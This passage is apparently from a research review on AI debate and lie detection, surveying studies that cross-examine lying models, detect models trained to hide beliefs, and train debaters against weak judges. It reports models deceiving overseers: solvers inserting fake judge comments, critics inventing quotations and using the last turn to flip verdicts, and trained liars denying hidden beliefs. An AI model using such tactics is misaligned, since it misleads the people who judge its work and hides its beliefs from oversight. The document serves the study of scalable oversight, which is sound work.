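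A mistaken model answers related questions from the same wrong beliefs, so its copies may agree with one another just as an honest debater's copies do. A lying model also has access to the truth, and may use it when a question doesn't seem likely to expose the lie.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether questioning a language model exposes its mistakes. One model made a factual claim, and a second asked it roughly seven questions before deciding whether the claim was true. The second was often the same model with different instructions. In one example, the first model said that Hera was the Greek god of marriage. When questioned, it named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as a goddess of marriage, and the questioner rejected the claim. Cohen and colleagues report that the method caught more than 70% of false claims, and that more than 80% of the claims it rejected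 were false.

Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. Where the questioner had accepted a false claim, the other model had given further wrong answers about 80% of the time. They suspect that these models held many false beliefs that agreed with each other. In one examination, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, then said under questioning that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges at each, but both answers are true of a cube. More questions about corners and edges might never produce a contradiction, because the model would be describing a real shape.

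The researchers also had models produce false claims on purpose. The questioner rejected between 76% and 99% of them when the verdict was a majority vote over three examinations. This is weak evidence about skilled lying, because some of the claims were absurd (one placed the town of Fontenay in Antarctica) and a questioner who knew the right answer could reject a claim without finding a contradiction.

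*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives an example of a model that didn't carry a falsehood over to its next answer. The task gives a long list of links between people, with one link missing, and asks whether a chain connects two of the people. A model invented a link, hid it among true ones and reached the wrong conclusion. On a simpler follow-up question, it reasoned correctly and didn't mention the invented link. An opponent who had both answers could show the judge that they conflict. It is hard to say whether the model was lying, since it may have taken a shortcut on the harder question.

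### Questioning models that lie on purpose

In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues ran an experiment close to cross-examination. They had a model tell a lie and asked it one yes-or-no question, then reset the conversation to the moment after the lie before asking the next, so that no answer could influence another. When they asked GPT-3.5 follow-up questions about its lies, without telling it to defend them, it maintained the lies more than 80% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when it could reason privately first.

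Their detector learned which patterns of answers to 48 fixed questions tend to follow a lie. It didn't look for contradictions. Most of the questions had nothing to do with the particular lie, and some were nonsense. The detector also worked on models and kinds of lies it hadn't been trained on.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this approach on newer models. They instructed 31 models to lie about trivia and trained 13 others to hide a behaviour or belief and deny it when asked. The table compares the trained liars with the models they were built from, which lied only when told to. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.50.

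| What the detector examines | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Its internal activity when asked whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Its answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI model that read the trained liars' private reasoning scored 0.82. This score overstates how well the method works, because Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed what the liar believed.

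Many of the trained liars' false denials covered the direct question but not everything that followed from it. One model had learned to believe that the user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, it said it had no information, but it used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, the version based on Qwen 3.6 acted on its hidden belief 78% of the time, either in the answer or in its private reasoning. A questioner without access to that reasoning could still find evidence of the lie by comparing many translations with the denial.

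In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025), the models argued for plausible wrong answers, which is closer to debate. Detectors that read the models' internal activity told deceptive arguments from honest ones 70–80% of the time for models with more than seven billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time for versions trained to reason. They did no better than chance on the smallest models. Such detectors did badly a year later on the models trained to lie, so these figures may not hold for a model that learned to deceive during debate training.

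Other researchers have models do the questioning. In *PICon* (2026), a questioner interviews a model that is playing a made-up person. If the person has a job, the questioner asks for the company, the manager's name, the office and the route to work. It looks for answers that contradict each other and for places or people that don't exist. Contradictions are failures of path consistency, while detecting nonexistent places or people requires checking the answers against the real world.

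*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes scripts that put pressure on a model with a hidden goal, for example by claiming to have its training logs open. A similar bluff worked in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), where a model played a guilty suspect. The detective claimed that police could track a GPS device, and the suspect accepted the claim and confessed, although the game contained no such evidence. A weak liar may therefore give up a story that it could have kept consistent. But an honest debater could also accept invented evidence and give up a true answer, so giving way under pressure isn't good evidence of lying.

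### Arguing with and against a belief

Most debate experiments assign one side the wrong answer and call that side dishonest, without checking what the model believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs first by asking four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, 300 moral and political questions, five times each and then in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view when the wording changed. The models then debated each other for three rounds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

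Models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments one model had written for both sides of a question, it rated those against the model's belief higher, especially for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The second suggests that a model can write a good case for something it doesn't believe.

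Neither result settles the matter, because the questions had no right answers, so an opponent couldn't trace a false claim to a fact that the judge could check. Belief may also have correlated with winning only because the models mostly shared the same views and those views were easier to defend, not because belief helped them argue.

Carro and colleagues also told models about a judge who probably disagreed with them, then let the models choose a side. The models tended to pick the judge's side over their own. In debates where the speakers took turns, the second speaker had a clear advantage. Training that rewards winning may therefore teach a debater what the judge likes to hear and how to use the last word.

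### How false claims win in trained debates

In a 2026 mathematics experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained models with winning as the goal. The solver and critic were a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right when it trained against a critic and 72.6% when it trained against the judge alone. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

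Without a critic, the solver learned to win by writing comments into its solution that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent, rather than by building a better false proof. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained such comments. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These false answers won because the judge had stopped checking, so a consistent story would have helped little.

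The impersonation disappeared when a critic took part, but some critics learned to make things up. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed it. Software that checked each quotation against the solution, as in the earlier reading experiments, would have caught the invented ones with very little computation. Letting the solver reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts, although the solver also used capital letters and made accusations in its replies.

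The Google DeepMind researchers accept some of this. In their account of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who may lie, because only the solver's first answer is kept after training. The critic's lies still do harm if they lead the judge to reject correct solutions.

In one variant, Brown-Cohen and Kenton instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and in one case revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought its accuracy back to about the normal peak. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. That fits the 2018 claim about lying, but the solver also recovered without a critic, so debate doesn't explain all of the recovery. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to train away than a goal that a model has learned.

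A further test separated knowing that a solution is wrong from convincing the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Even an opponent who knows which answer is false can lose if the judge won't accept the evidence.

The reinforcement-learning experiment on debate games from July 2026 used Qwen3-30B debaters on school competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The solver's final accuracy fell between that of solvers trained against the judge alone and solvers trained on the correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge came to reject more and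 more correct solutions. The critic won despite contradicting itself, so it didn't need path consistency.

The best-of-N experiment by Arcadia Alignment shows how a judge can reward a specific claim without checking it. One problem asked for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree, and a solver had guessed a formula that happened to fit the sample case. One critique went through several small trees without finding a case where the formula failed, but still insisted that it must be wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. That estimate fell to zero with a second critique, which claimed that for a tree with a centre and two neighbours, the answer is 4 but the formula gives 6.

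Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail here, but the winning critique gave the right answer as 4 when it is 5. The first move reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour takes three more moves on average. A dishonest critic could use a wrong number to attack a correct formula, and the judge would have to redo the calculation to notice.

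The honest side was at a disadvantage in this experiment because the researchers turned off private reasoning to save money. Critics had to look for flaws in front of the judge, and they had often raised and withdrawn several false ones before they found a real one.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) didn't train their models. They let the critic decide whether to agree with the solver, and compared these debates with sessions in which the solver explained its answer alone.

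| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in the judge's accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Mathematics | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 1.5 (not significant) |
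| GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Code | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.6 (not significant) |

Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were largely copying the critic. With the GPT-OSS models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 90% when the critic was right and 56% when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must come from harder questions, where critics and judges both make mistakes. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. When a critic sincerely endorses a wrong solution, there is no lie to expose and no one argues against the solution.

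### Comparing a liar's answers across branches

None of the 2026 experiments used cross-examination. They included a limited form of precommitment, because the solver writes out its whole solution before the critic sees it. In versions with a reply, the solver can still reinterpret what it wrote. The critic commits to nothing before reading the solution, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton think gives it a clear advantage. Only the older MNIST experiment has compared debates with and without a committed final answer.

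Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model adapts its lies to each branch of a debate. The hangman experiment compares branches, but the model has no false claim to defend. In the lie-detection studies, researchers interview models that are lying, but don't check whether the answers change with the line of questioning.

A direct test could combine the two. Researchers would have a model defend a wrong answer, save the debate after an early claim, and continue it several times with an opponent who attacks a different part each time. In every branch, the opponent would ask the same question about the early claim. The researchers would then count how often the model's answers conflict and check whether each is tailored to the attack in its branch. They would need the same measurements for models defending correct answers, since honest models' answers also vary. Comparing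 debaters with and without private notes would show whether a lying model stops adapting its story to each attack when it can write the story down.

Some of the data needed to test for consistency already exists. Arcadia Alignment generated 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, but scored them only by whether they persuaded the judge and whether the solution was correct. Someone could check whether the replies that defend wrong programs describe the same line of code differently depending on the critique.
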